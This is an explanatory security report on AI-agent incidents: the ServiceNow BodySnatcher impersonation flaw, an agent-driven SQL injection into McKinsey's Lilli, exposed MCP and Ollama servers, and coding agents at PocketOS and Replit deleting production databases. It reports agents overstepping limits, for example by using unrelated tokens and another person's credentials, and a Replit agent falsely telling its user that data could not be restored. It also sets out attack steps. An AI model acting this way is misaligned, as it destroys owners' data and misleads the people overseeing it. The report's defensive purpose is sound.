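Large companies use ServiceNow's software to handle internal requests, such as an employee's order for a laptop. Its chat interface did not properly check who was sending a request. In October 2025 Aaron Costello, a researcher at the security company AppOmni, found that an outsider who knew an employee's email address could act as that employee and run agents on the employer's ServiceNow system. AppOmni published the flaw, CVE-2025-12420, in January 2026 under the name BodySnatcher.

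ThaiCERT's *Critical AI-Driven Vulnerability Discovered in ServiceNow Could Lead to Full System Compromise* (2026) reports that 85% of the Fortune 500 use ServiceNow. Fewer had the affected components. AppOmni says nearly half of its Fortune 100 customers used them, but nobody has published a total.

### How the chat interface identified people

Virtual Agent is ServiceNow's chatbot. It matches each request an employee types to a topic, a fixed series of steps that a developer has written for one job, such as resetting a password. The original chatbot could not choose its own actions, despite its name. Companies can use the Virtual Agent API to offer the chatbot in Slack or Microsoft Teams, so employees can file a ticket without logging in to ServiceNow.

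Victor Chen, a ServiceNow employee, explains in a guide for customers how the interface handles a message from an outside service:

1. The outside service authenticates itself, for instance with a secret token.
2. The service passes on the user's email address.
3. ServiceNow finds the profile with that address and links the user to it. ServiceNow calls this auto-linking.

ServiceNow relies on the outside service to verify who is typing and report the right email address, and does not ask for the employee's password. Because email addresses are not secret, security depends on keeping strangers from posing as the outside service.

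When customers set up such a connection themselves, they choose their own secret. ServiceNow's *Configure Message Authentication for inbound communication* (2025) tells the administrator to generate a token, and also offers a stricter method in which the outside service signs each message with the secret.

### Two weak checks

ServiceNow later released Now Assist AI Agents, an application that adds agents to its platform. The application came with several ready-made connections to the Virtual Agent API, and these had two weaknesses.

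ServiceNow shipped the connections with the same token in every customer's installation and did not change it, so anyone who learned the token could present it to any company that had the connections switched on. The token alone was of little use to an attacker, because ServiceNow still treated the sender as an unknown outsider.

Once a sender had presented the token, the connections accepted any existing user's email address and linked the sender to that user, without requiring a password or a second factor such as a code from the user's phone. The attacker also bypassed the company's normal login page, so any second factor required there did not stop the attacker.

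An outsider could act as any user because companies shared the same secret and linking an account required only an email address. With a separate secret for each company, the attacker would have had to steal the target company's secret first. Even with a valid token, the attacker could not have impersonated a user if linking had required a second factor.

### What impersonation allowed without agents

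AppOmni considers the risk from the two weaknesses "relatively minimal" without the agents. The most Costello could do was send a message to the company's human support staff, if the company offered that option. An attacker could pose as the administrator and ask them for an account for a new contractor. ServiceNow sent the replies to an address configured in advance, so the attacker could not read them.

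This assessment may be a little generous, since one convincing message that appeared to come from an administrator could be enough. But the attacker would still have had to deceive a person, who might have phoned the administrator to check.

### How the agents turned it into control of the system

ServiceNow had created the new connections so that other companies' agents could work with its own. It also provided a separate API for this, which required callers to have a ServiceNow account. But that API only rearranged each request and placed it in the queue that the chatbot already used. Costello worked out the format and sent the same kind of request through the Virtual Agent API, which required only the shared secret and an email address.

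The request selected an internal topic that could run any active agent the impersonated user had permission to use. AppOmni writes that people who knew the platform had generally believed an agent could run, outside testing, only in a chat channel where the company had deployed it. ServiceNow prevented customers from opening the topic in its design tool, so they had little chance of discovering what it could do.

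Costello then needed an agent that every customer had. ServiceNow supplied one as an example with the application, and it had a tool that could create a record in any table. ServiceNow stores user accounts and their roles as records too, so a tool for creating records could also create administrators. The demonstration went as follows:

1. The attacker sends a message with the shared secret and an administrator's email address. ServiceNow links the conversation to the administrator.
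2. The message selects the internal topic and tells the example agent to create a user account and give it the administrator role.
3. The agent prepares the account and asks for confirmation, because its tool runs in a supervised mode.
4. The attacker sends another message telling the agent to proceed, and does so again when the agent is ready to assign the role.
5. The attacker sets a password for the new account through the ordinary "Forgot Password?" page and logs in as an administrator.

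The requests for confirmation went to the preconfigured address, so the attacker never saw them but only had to wait a few seconds before answering. The supervised mode gave no protection because ServiceNow accepted the answer from the same conversation as the request. A similar failure occurred in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study in which researchers attacked agents for two weeks. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) recounts that one agent asked for confirmation twice before a destructive reset and accepted both confirmations from the outsider who had requested the reset.

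| | Impersonation in the chatbot | Impersonation with agents |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker could start | A message to support staff | Any active agent that the impersonated user could run |
| Whether a person had to be deceived | Yes | No |
| Effect of not seeing the replies | The attacker could not hold a conversation | Small, because the agent itself kept track of the account it had created |
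| Most serious result AppOmni showed | A phishing message in an administrator's name | A working administrator account |

Single sign-on, which sends every login through one central page, could have stopped this demonstration at step 5 by keeping the attacker out of the new account. AppOmni points out that a more careful attacker could have got around this by telling the agent to permit direct logins, or to create a new interface to the data that needed no login.

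### Severity, repair and evidence of abuse

AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and ServiceNow fixed it on 30 October by changing the secret and removing the example agent. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), appeared on 12 January with a CVSS score of 9.3. Two components needed an update:

| Component | Fixed versions |
|---|---|
| Now Assist AI Agents | 5.1.18 and 5.2.19 |
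| Virtual Agent API | 3.15.2 and 4.0.4 |

AppOmni says that customers on ServiceNow's own cloud did not have to do anything. But according to the official record, ServiceNow updated the systems it hosts and also supplied an update to hosted customers "with unique configurations" and to customers who run the software themselves. The record advises anyone who has not applied the update to do so.

ServiceNow emailed customers about the flaw in October, but it kept its advisory on a portal that only customers could open, according to The Stack, a technology news site. Costello told the site that ServiceNow said it had delayed the public identifier to give customers with their own installations time to update. This explanation is reasonable because the flaw depended on a shared secret, so companies that had not updated would have been easy to attack once the details were public.

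ServiceNow said it had no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw before the fix, according to CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation*. CISA also recorded exploitation as "none" in January. An intruder would have acted under a real user's identity, making the actions harder to find in the logs, although an unexplained administrator account should have stood out. According to TechInformed's *ServiceNow issue turns SaaS patching into a data exposure test* (2026), ServiceNow fixed a separate flaw in June 2026 that let outsiders query some customers' systems without logging in, and it attributed those queries to security researchers or customers.

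AppOmni calls BodySnatcher the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found by then. It gives no ranking to support this, and it sells a product that monitors ServiceNow agents. The high severity score is easier to defend, because an attacker needed no account and no action by a victim, and could take control of the whole installation.

### What each recommendation would have stopped

Changing the secret and removing one agent did not prevent customers from building the same combination themselves. AppOmni therefore recommends three lasting measures.

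| Measure | What it would have stopped | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| A second factor for account linking | The impersonation in step 1 | A program calling on its own cannot complete it without a person |
| Review of agents before release | The use in step 2 of an agent that can write to any table | ServiceNow, not the customer, had built this agent |
| Removal of unused agents | The same step, because the topic runs only active agents | The attacker could look for another active agent |

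The second authentication factor would have given the most protection, since it would have covered every agent and the support staff. AppOmni warns that administrators have to both change the account-linking setting and make sure the linking script carries out the check. It prefers an authenticator app to text messages, which criminals can intercept by taking over a phone number.

This measure suits a person in a chat window better than it suits other companies' agents, the intended users of the connections. For such an agent, a person would have to approve the link, or the agent would have to present an access token issued for that person, as the Model Context Protocol's authorization rules envisage.

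AppOmni recommends that companies review their own agents before deploying them. For the example agent, a review would have been useful at ServiceNow, where someone could have asked why a demonstration needed to write to every table. If the agent's tool could have created only support tickets, an impostor could have filled the system with false tickets but could not have used that tool to create an administrator.

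A customer could have protected itself by switching off the example agent. But ServiceNow's *Control Tower release notes* (2025) say that some agents are on by default, so a company may have active agents that nobody there chose. AppOmni suggests looking for them with ServiceNow's AI Control Tower, which flags agents that have been idle for more than 90 days. A newly installed agent would be exposed for three months before it was flagged. It would be safer to switch off every supplied agent at installation and turn each on only when someone needs it.

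Costello told The Stack that customers can do little about a flaw in the vendor's software. He advised keeping an inventory of agents and what each can do, and checking it regularly for agents with more power than the organisation needs. An inventory could have revealed the example agent's tool, but not the shared secret or the hidden route to the agents.

### Email addresses as identity elsewhere

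ServiceNow still offers auto-linking for Slack, Microsoft Teams and Workplace, a chat service from Facebook. Its *Account linking in pre-built messaging integrations* (2026) says that a user whose email addresses match is "automatically linked (authenticated)". The example script reads the address from a service's response instead of accepting whatever the sender types, so this does not reproduce BodySnatcher. An attacker would have to take over the employee's chat account or get the service to report a false address.

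The mistake of trusting an unverified email address predates agents. Many business applications use Microsoft's identity service, Entra ID, for logins. In 2023, Omer Cohen of the company Descope showed that some of them identified people by an email address that nobody had verified. An attacker could sign in with their own account, present a victim's address and take over the victim's account in the application. Semperis (2025), an identity security company, tested applications again and found many still vulnerable. The usual remedy is to identify each user by a permanent account number from the login service, which the user cannot edit.

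### A misidentified caller and a misled model

In BodySnatcher, ServiceNow's ordinary code labelled the attacker as an administrator, and the agent did what an administrator is entitled to request. The attacker's message did not have to deceive the model, override other instructions or disguise its purpose. It could be called a direct prompt injection, but a model trained to refuse every injection would have had no reason to refuse it.

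Costello had previously shown an attack on the same product that did mislead an agent. AppOmni describes how a user with few rights filed a ticket with instructions in its description. When an administrator's agent processed the ticket, it called a more powerful agent, which copied a confidential ticket into the first one, where the user could read it. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on at the time. The company told Costello that the agents' behaviour was intended and clarified its documentation.

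The two attacks need different defences. A second factor would not have helped in the ticket attack, because the administrator was genuine and had already logged in. The supervised mode could have helped, because that administrator would have been asked to confirm copying a confidential ticket, which they had not requested. In BodySnatcher, a second factor would have stopped the attacker at the start, while the supervised mode achieved nothing. Narrower tools would have reduced the harm in both attacks.

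Sometimes the model itself decides who a user is. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher changed their Discord display name to that of the agent's owner and messaged the agent from a new channel. The agent accepted the name, deleted its owner's files and gave the researcher administrative access. The study suggests giving the agent the owner's permanent Discord user ID, which would partly solve the problem. Checking identity in ordinary code would be more dependable, though BodySnatcher shows that such a check can still fail if it accepts weak evidence, such as an email address.

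Code can also identify one caller correctly and then apply the result to a different caller. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) describes MCP servers that store a legitimate user's authorization and reuse it for later calls from a different agent, so the attacker does not have to steal a credential or impersonate anyone. GitHub's lockdown mode had a related flaw on shared servers. A server avoids these flaws by checking the actual caller's rights on every call.

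## McKinsey's Lilli: an internal AI platform with interfaces open to anyone

*How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, which the security startup CodeWall published on 9 March 2026, reports that 22 interfaces of Lilli, the consultancy's internal AI assistant, required no proof of identity. CodeWall had directed its own AI agent at Lilli, and a database flaw in one of these interfaces let the agent read employees' data.

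More than 43,000 employees could use Lilli to ask a model questions, analyse documents and search the firm's research. They sent over 500,000 prompts a month, on subjects including client projects, finances and mergers.

### How the agent got in

The agent started with a domain name and no login. It found Lilli's API documentation on the open internet. The documentation described more than 200 endpoints, the addresses at which an API accepts requests. Most required a login, but 22 did not.

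One of the 22 open interfaces saved employees' searches in the database. It received them as JSON, a text format that pairs field names with values. For example, a request might pair the field name `query` with the value `bank mergers`, and the program would build an SQL command to store `bank mergers` in the column `query`. Lilli's developers had parameterised the values, so the database could not interpret them as commands, but the program pasted the field names straight into the SQL. Because the sender of a request also chooses the field names, an attacker could put SQL in one and the database would run it.

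This mistake is easy to make because a parameter can replace only a value, not the name of a column. A program that has to accept varying field names should compare each one with a fixed list of columns and reject any name that isn't on it.

CodeWall describes the attack as follows:

1. The agent noticed that the database's error messages repeated its field names word for word. This suggested that the names reached the SQL command unchecked.
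2. It tried 15 variations, and each error message revealed a little more of the command's structure.
3. The interface began to return production data, including an employee's identifier.
4. The agent combined this flaw with a missing authorization check and read individual employees' search histories. The missing check was the same fault as in the shop that lets any customer open any order.

CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that the attack took two hours and $20 worth of model use. He said McKinsey's own tools and outside testers had missed the flaw for over two years, and that ZAP, a widely used scanner, also missed it. *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform* (2026), a sceptical commentary, describes the flaw as credible and notes that most testing tools try malicious values and ignore field names. It describes the claim that the agent gained full read and write access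 in two hours as less credible, because extracting data this way is usually slow and CodeWall published few technical details.

### What the agent could reach and what it took

| Data | CodeWall's figure | What the public evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 46.5 million | CodeWall says it could reach them, but not how many it read |
| Files | 728,000 | The agent could list the names; whether it could open the files is disputed |
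| User accounts | 57,000 | The agent read at least one employee's identifier |
| Custom assistants and workspaces | 384,000 and 94,000 | CodeWall published only the totals |
| Document excerpts used for search | 3.68 million | CodeWall says it could reach them, but not how many it read |
| Model configurations, including system prompts | 95 | CodeWall says it found them, and has not reported changing any |

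CodeWall says the file records included direct download addresses. But a person close to McKinsey told the Financial Times (*McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*) that the firm stored the files separately and that they were "never at risk". Nobody has published a test that shows whether the files were at risk.

CodeWall alerted McKinsey on 1 March, and by the end of the next day the firm had closed the open endpoints, blocked the public documentation and taken its development environment offline. McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) confirms the vulnerability and says the firm fixed it within hours. An investigation with an outside forensics firm found "no evidence that client data or client confidential information were accessed" by the researcher or any other unauthorized party.

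The two accounts are largely compatible, because CodeWall counted what its agent could reach, while McKinsey investigated what someone had opened. McKinsey's statement also covers only client information, so it does not contradict CodeWall's report that the agent read employees' search histories. But a consultant's searches may well name a client, so those histories may contain client information too. McKinsey also did not say in the statement how far back it investigated, although Price says the flaw went unnoticed for more than two years.

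There is no public evidence that anyone copied the 46.5 million messages. CodeWall says it accessed only what it needed to confirm each flaw and its extent. It sells automated attack testing, so it has reason to emphasize the largest totals, while McKinsey has reason to play them down. According to Price, McKinsey's security team read and amended the post before publication. That makes the figures less likely to be invented, but it does not mean McKinsey confirmed them.

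Price also told The Stack that he took McKinsey's public policy on reporting flaws as permission to test. According to the sceptical commentary, such a policy does not automatically cover a production database, and nobody has confirmed that this one did. CodeWall's claim that its agent chose the target "autonomously" also needs qualifying, because Price had asked a model for high-profile organisations with such policies.

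### Why write access to system prompts matters

A system prompt is a set of instructions that a developer's program adds to every conversation. Lilli's system prompts determined how it answered, how it cited sources and what it refused to do. McKinsey kept them in the same database as the chats, and CodeWall says the flaw let an attacker write to that database as well as read it.

An intruder who changed one of these prompts could have changed Lilli's answers for every employee whose conversations used it, without changing the code. For example, if the intruder had instructed the model to understate a company's debts, consultants would have received plausible figures from their own firm's tool and might have passed them on to a client. CodeWall also suggests that an intruder could have removed safety instructions, or made Lilli include confidential details in text that employees would paste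 into outside documents.

This is worse than an ordinary prompt injection because the planted text would have replaced the developer's instructions rather than competing with them. Training a model to prioritize the developer's instructions would have made it follow the intruder's more reliably.

The number of prompts at risk is uncertain. Rajat Rai, a security director quoted by The Stack, refers to "95 writable system prompts". In its own post, CodeWall lists 95 configurations across 12 model types among the things the agent found outside the database, but does not say how many were prompts the agent could have rewritten.

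CodeWall also has not published proof that it could write to the table of prompts. The open endpoint had to save searches, so its database account needed permission to add rows to one table. If McKinsey had given that account no rights to the prompts, an attacker could not have used the SQL flaw to alter them.

CodeWall says a changed prompt "leaves no log trail". *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform* calls this too absolute, because a database can log changes and a company can keep earlier versions of its configuration. A company could also store prompts with its code, so that every change needs a colleague's review. The program serving employees would then need only read access to the prompts.

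### Why prototype interfaces stay open

McKinsey has not explained why the 22 endpoints lacked a login. *Building Lilli at the speed of change*, published by McKinsey, says the team built the first version in about five weeks in 2023, tried it with 200 users and opened it to all employees by October. The open endpoints could be a shortcut left over from those first weeks, but developers could equally have added them later.

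Many tools come with settings meant for a developer trying them out alone. LiteLLM is a gateway, a program that passes a company's requests to several model providers and holds their keys. Its example configuration includes a sample administrator key. The security company Wiz tried that key on 3,074 gateways exposed to the internet, and 294 accepted it, according to The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin* (2026). In Wiz's tests, the sample key exposed the providers' keys and could lead to access to the owner's cloud account.

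Another common default is to listen on all network interfaces, as mcp-atlassian did, which lets other machines connect to the server. Akamai reviewed about 300 official MCP servers with an AI-supported tool and found this default in the server for Apache Pinot, a database for analysing constantly updated data. The server also had no login, so anyone who could connect could run queries on the database with the server's own credentials. The flaw, CVE-2026-49257, has the maximum CVSS score of 10.

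Akamai reported the problem to StarTree, the company behind the Pinot server, on 30 September 2025. StarTree added a login two weeks later but left it off by default. Akamai lists only versions up to 1.1.0 as affected, whereas OSV's *PYSEC-2026-410* (2026), an advisory that credits an independent researcher, lists every version up to 3.0.1. The advisory's range is more useful to operators because anyone who followed the project's setup instructions for network use still got an open server. Some of the server's 14 tools could change table settings if its database account had the rights. Version 3.1.0, released on 25 May 2026, listens only locally by default and accepts connections from other machines only if the login is on.

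Safe defaults can also fail when developers package a program differently. Ollama, a program for running models on one's own hardware, has no login on its local API, but after a normal installation it accepts connections only from the same machine. *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that Ollama's own example for Docker, which packages programs in containers, opens the port to other machines. Blocking the port with `ufw`, a common Linux firewall tool, does not help, because Docker routes the traffic around it. The developer can fix this by telling Docker to publish the port only on the local address.

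Prototypes also leak keys through web pages. A developer in a hurry may let the page call a model provider directly, which sends the provider's key to every visitor's browser, where the visitor can read it. It is safer for the browser to call the company's own server, which holds the key, checks the visitor's login and limits spending. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes underground trade in model credentials and attacks that left victims with fraudulent cloud bills in the hundreds of thousands.

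An open prototype does little harm while it holds only invented records, but developers often connect prototypes to real systems to see whether they are useful. TROOPERS's *Breaking the Control Plane*, a conference talk on MCP servers, says companies frequently deploy them as "developer tooling" even though they hold production credentials. CloudSEK, a security company, found such a server at an unnamed customer. The server required no login, and CloudSEK used its audio-download tool to obtain live cloud credentials from the metadata service and database passwords from files on the machine. Outsiders cannot check the case, and CloudSEK sells the product that found the server, but each step matches a documented flaw in other MCP servers.

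### How many servers are open

The security company Knostic searched for MCP servers with Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines, using more than 100 filters for typical MCP responses. It found 1,862, Goldberg reports in *Exposing the Unseen*. The researchers checked 119 by hand, requesting each server's list of tools without logging in, and all 119 returned it. They did not run any of the tools.

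Knostic mapped servers that responded to an opening message sent without credentials, so its sample may have excluded servers that rejected such messages. The result therefore does not mean that every MCP server lacks a login. A server may also publicly list tools that do not work.

A later scan found many more. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* counted 12,520 open services on 28 April 2026 and more than 21,000 by 6 May. Censys began scanning only on 24 April, so much of that increase probably reflects the scanner's progress. Of the 12,520 services, 1,056 advertised direct access to databases and 687 advertised control of the machine, such as running commands. Censys did not run any tools either. It suspects that many of the servers are hobby projects or tests, and at least one looked like a honeypot, a decoy that researchers set up to watch attackers.

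Open model servers let outsiders use a model at the owner's expense. According to Cornelißen, the security company Rapid7 found 7,675 open Ollama servers in a scan on 10 November 2026. Rapid7 checked each server's list of models for entries that the owner was unlikely to have added, and found signs of access by outsiders on 4,209 servers, or 54.8%. For example, 3,091 had models with names that looked like an intruder's markers, and 1,817 had models loaded from a bare IP address.

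Other counts are much higher than Rapid7's because they measure different things, so its lower figure doesn't show that the problem has shrunk. For SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers*, researchers working with Censys found more than 175,000 open Ollama servers over 293 days, according to *Open Source AI Creates Big Security Risks Beyond Tech Guardrails*. Such a total includes machines that were online only briefly. A single Shodan query returned over 25,000 in April 2026, up from 1,139 in September 2025, but insecurestack's *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* attributes part of the rise to better indexing. Decoys also inflate the numbers. When Censys removed machines with suspiciously many services in September 2025, about 10,600 Ollama services remained, according to its *Ollama Drama*.

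### What attackers do with open model servers

Much of the traffic to open servers is reconnaissance. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 decoys that imitated misconfigured model servers and gateways. The first malicious request arrived within five hours. Over four weeks, 11,312 addresses sent 426,832 requests. About three-quarters of the requests only gathered information about the server, for instance by listing its models. Only about 6% of the addresses, or roughly 680, sent requests for a model to generate output.

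Some attackers use the models to attack others. On 12 June 2026, Sysdig observed someone using an open Ollama server to make the decisions for an automated attack program. The program scanned a target, matched it to known flaws, wrote code to exploit them and tried to break in. Sysdig could reconstruct the method because the program sent its full instructions to the model with every request. Zenity's *Bring Your Own Agent* records a similar case from March, in which an outsider sent an Ollama server the definitions of more than 150 hacking tools.

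SC Media's *Internet-exposed Ollama AI servers widespread* reports that 48% of the servers in the SentinelOne study supported tool calling, which it associates with running code and reaching other systems. But a model only requests tool calls and does not run them. A stranger who connects can therefore use the model to direct their own tools, as the attackers did in both of these cases, but does not automatically gain access to the owner's tools.

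The owner can lose more than computing time. Rapid7 found encoded file paths on 55 servers, which suggests that intruders were trying to read password files and cloud settings, although Cornelißen notes there is no proof they succeeded. On 79% of the servers, the list of models included one that runs in Ollama's paid cloud. If such a server was signed in, strangers could have used the owner's account.

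*When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes intrusions into exposed AI systems, including LiteLLM gateways, in which attackers collected credentials and mined cryptocurrency. In October, *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) reported that attackers had built an agent to take over exposed models for the same purposes.

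### Checks before release

A company can start by listing its AI servers and all their endpoints, including those on test machines, and naming a person responsible for each. A script can then call every endpoint without credentials and block the release if any responds that isn't on a short list of deliberately public ones. Lilli's documentation already listed more than 200 endpoints, so such a script could have found the 22 open ones, though it would have missed the SQL flaw. The company should also test from outside its own network, as Cornelißen advises for Ollama, because a Docker setting, for example, can expose a server that looks private in its own configuration.

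Denying access by default makes a forgotten setting less dangerous. If every endpoint requires a login unless a developer marks it as public, forgetting to do so breaks a feature, which someone will notice and report. Pinot's MCP server now applies this principle by refusing to open to the network without a login. A gateway could likewise refuse to start while it still has the example key.

Authentication has to cover every route into the system. On an MCP server, CloudSEK recommends requiring it for the opening message and the list of tools as well as the tool calls. A login would have kept CodeWall's agent out of Lilli, but an employee or someone with a stolen employee account could still have exploited the SQL flaw, so Lilli also needed the fixed list of field names and a database account limited to saving searches.

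Test systems should contain made-up records and use keys that work nowhere else. This would protect a prototype that someone leaves online after a trial, provided that nobody connects it to real data until it has passed the same checks as a production system. It would not have protected Lilli's main database, which had to store employees' real conversations.

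## PocketOS: a coding agent deletes a production database without an attacker

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. It had a staging environment, a separate copy of its system for testing changes, but it had also stored a token that worked on the live system in a file its coding agent could read. On 24 April 2026 the agent used that token to delete the production database, although nobody had attacked the company or planted any instructions.

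### The deletion and the recovery

The agent was Cursor, the code editor from the Supabase demonstration, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the events a day later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine task in staging when it ran into a credential that did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a virtual disk at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company.

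The agent needed a token to do that and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains with Railway's command-line tool. The agent sent one deletion request to Railway's API, and nine seconds later the volume was gone, along with the live database it held and the volume's backups.

On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. The newest backup PocketOS could restore was three months old, so Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Euronews (2026) reported an outage of more than 30 hours.

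On 27 April Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the API call had also marked the backups as deleted, so they looked unavailable to the customer. Railway also keeps separate "disaster backups" offsite in case a data centre fails. Abdelwahab does not say which copy Railway restored, but when Crane first reported that the backups were gone, Railway evidently still had at least one that he could not see.

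### The agent's departure from its task

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and that it had violated every principle it was given. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions against reading this as a real confession, because a model generates such text from patterns in its training data and the conversation. A wrong guess is a plausible explanation for the deletion, but the agent's text is weak evidence for it.

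The text also quoted a rule against destructive commands in Git, the program developers use to track code versions. As quoted, the rule did not mention storage volumes. A careful employee would have understood that it applied to volumes too, but a written rule is a poor safeguard if it relies on the reader to apply it to cases it doesn't mention.

Before the incident, Anthropic had already reported an increase in "overly agentic behavior in computer-use settings" in its system card for Opus 4.6, the document describing its tests of the model. The increase did not affect its decision to release the model. In the video commentary *Claude Opus 4.6 is Smarter — and Harder to Monitor*, Claudius Papirus recounts an example from Anthropic's internal testing. The model had to create a pull request on GitHub but was not logged in. Instead of asking for credentials, it searched the system, found another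 person's access token and used it.

The agent at PocketOS could run commands and read files, so any key on the machine was in effect one of its permissions. It did not need a tool for managing Railway, so a list of its tools would not have revealed the danger. To know what a coding agent can do, a company has to search the machine for credentials as well as check the agent's tools.

The company can also run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that contains only the files for the task. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, since developers have to configure each new capability. That maintenance is reasonable for an agent that could otherwise reach production keys.

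### The token, the API and the backups

Crane and Railway disagree about how much access Railway's tokens give. Crane writes that every token is "effectively root", meaning it can do anything. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed and that this one was the widest kind, with access to the whole account. He concedes that Railway's token creation process did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest path gave too much access.

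Both are partly right. According to Railway's *Public API*, a project token works in only one environment of one project, so a token for staging could not have deleted the live volume. But the three kinds of token that customers can create in the dashboard differ in where they work, and none is limited to a particular operation, such as managing domains. If PocketOS needed to change the domains of its live application, even a project token for that environment might have been able to delete the live volume.

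The API carried out deletions immediately, without a confirmation step. Railway's dashboard was safer because it kept a deleted volume for 48 hours. Railway (2025) had announced a way to recover deleted volumes the previous August, but had not extended it to the API.

Railway had a warning 11 days before the PocketOS incident. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), the customer antjanlaban reported losing production data after deleting the wrong one of two volumes through the same API call. A Railway employee answered that the deletion was permanent and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. The customer did not mention an agent, so this may well have been a human mistake. The employee did not mention the disaster backups, so it is unclear whether Railway could have restored that database too.

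Customers had also noticed the problem with backups. In *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*, a user called tlonny, who often wiped test volumes, worried about wiping production by accident and losing the backups too. Railway's documentation stated this limitation. Crane objects that a copy which disappears with the original should not be called a backup.

The first four rows of the table below fit OWASP's three causes of excessive agency. The last row does not, because the location of the backups made the deletion much more harmful but gave the agent no extra power.

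| What went wrong | Type of excess | What would have limited the harm |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tried to fix a credential error by deleting storage | Autonomy | Stopping to ask the developer |
| The agent could search unrelated files and send any request | Functionality | A sandbox with only the task's files and limited network access |
| A token for managing domains worked on the whole account | Permissions | A token limited to staging, or to domain operations |
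| The API deleted the volume at once | Autonomy | Approval outside the agent's control, or a delay |
| The backups disappeared with the volume | None | A recent copy in a separate account |

### Responsibility and repairs

Crane blames Cursor, Railway and the design of the backups. He points out that PocketOS used a leading model with explicit safety rules, and that Cursor advertised guardrails against destructive commands. He left the question of the model's responsibility for later. Railway says its API honoured a properly authenticated request, as it would for any script, but accepted that its API and token design needed work. Tom's Hardware had found no statement from Cursor or Anthropic by the time Railway restored the data.

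Crane says little about PocketOS's role in the loss. The company left a long-lived token on disk and had no recent copy of its data outside Railway. Crane says he would never have stored the token if he had known what it could do. That is a fair defence for storing the token, but it doesn't excuse the lack of a recent outside copy. Railway was still better able to prevent the loss, because it could protect every customer with one change to its API.

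Railway made that change within days. Its *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, announced that volumes deleted through the API would also remain recoverable for 48 hours. Abdelwahab adds that Railway now also delays deleting the backups. Railway currently tells agents to choose the narrowest token for the job. It also offers a browser login for its MCP server, which avoids leaving token files on the machine.

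Abdelwahab goes too far in claiming that an agent cannot "go rogue" through this server because its set of tools is fixed. A fixed tool can still delete something important. The agent at PocketOS also would not have been confined to those tools, since it could send requests to the API directly.

The backups still depend on the volume, and Railway's *Backups* warns that wiping it deletes them all. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* says that only offsite copies made by the customer survive the deletion of a volume or project. It recommends automating these copies and practising a restore, noting how long the restore takes and how old the copy is. A practice restore at PocketOS would have exposed the three-month gap before the company needed the data.

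### Why a filter for malicious text would not have helped

The PocketOS agent read an error and a file containing a real token, and neither contained an instruction to delete anything. The attacks on Agentforce and Supabase, by contrast, began with text that a filter might have recognised as an instruction from a stranger. Even a perfect detector of injected instructions would have found nothing at PocketOS, and a model that never obeyed such instructions could have made the same mistake.

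A program that checked each command before the agent ran it could have blocked a request to delete a volume during a task that did not require deletion, regardless of what prompted the request.

### Replit: one database for testing and production

In July 2025, an agent from Replit, a platform for building applications by chatting with an agent, deleted the live database of an application that Jason Lemkin was building. Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*, reports that the deletion happened during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the live system. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. According to SaaStr, a community for software businesses that Lemkin founded, he had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters not to make changes.

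The agent also told him, falsely, that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it himself. Anyone in this position should check the vendor's documentation or ask its staff before believing an agent's claim that data cannot be restored.

The freeze existed only as an instruction to the model. Testing and production shared one database, which Lemkin had not realised, so the agent could alter live records while working on the application. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced separate databases, better recovery and a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. The separate databases were in beta testing at first, according to heise online's *Vibe coding service Replit deletes production database*.

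Replit now says that its agent cannot modify the production database and can read only a copy of it. Changes to the structure of the test database reach production when the developer publishes the application. Replit flags any changes that could remove data and waits for approval. If someone deletes the whole production database, support staff can restore it within seven days. These protections apply to databases that Replit manages. If a developer connects the application to an outside database, the permissions of that connection determine what the agent can damage.

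PocketOS already had the separate environments that Lemkin lacked, but its token worked in both. Separate environments protect production only if each has its own credentials.

These accidents still happen with newer models. In July, Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a production environment for a test one and destroyed a developer's database. Backups saved only part of the data.

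### When to ask a person

Crane wants destructive operations to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself. His suggestions include typing the volume's name and approving the deletion by text message or email. Typing the name would not meet his requirement, because an agent with a broad token could look it up and supply it. ServiceNow's supervised mode failed for a similar reason, since it accepted the answer from the same conversation as the request. A message to the owner's phone is better if the agent cannot read or answer it.

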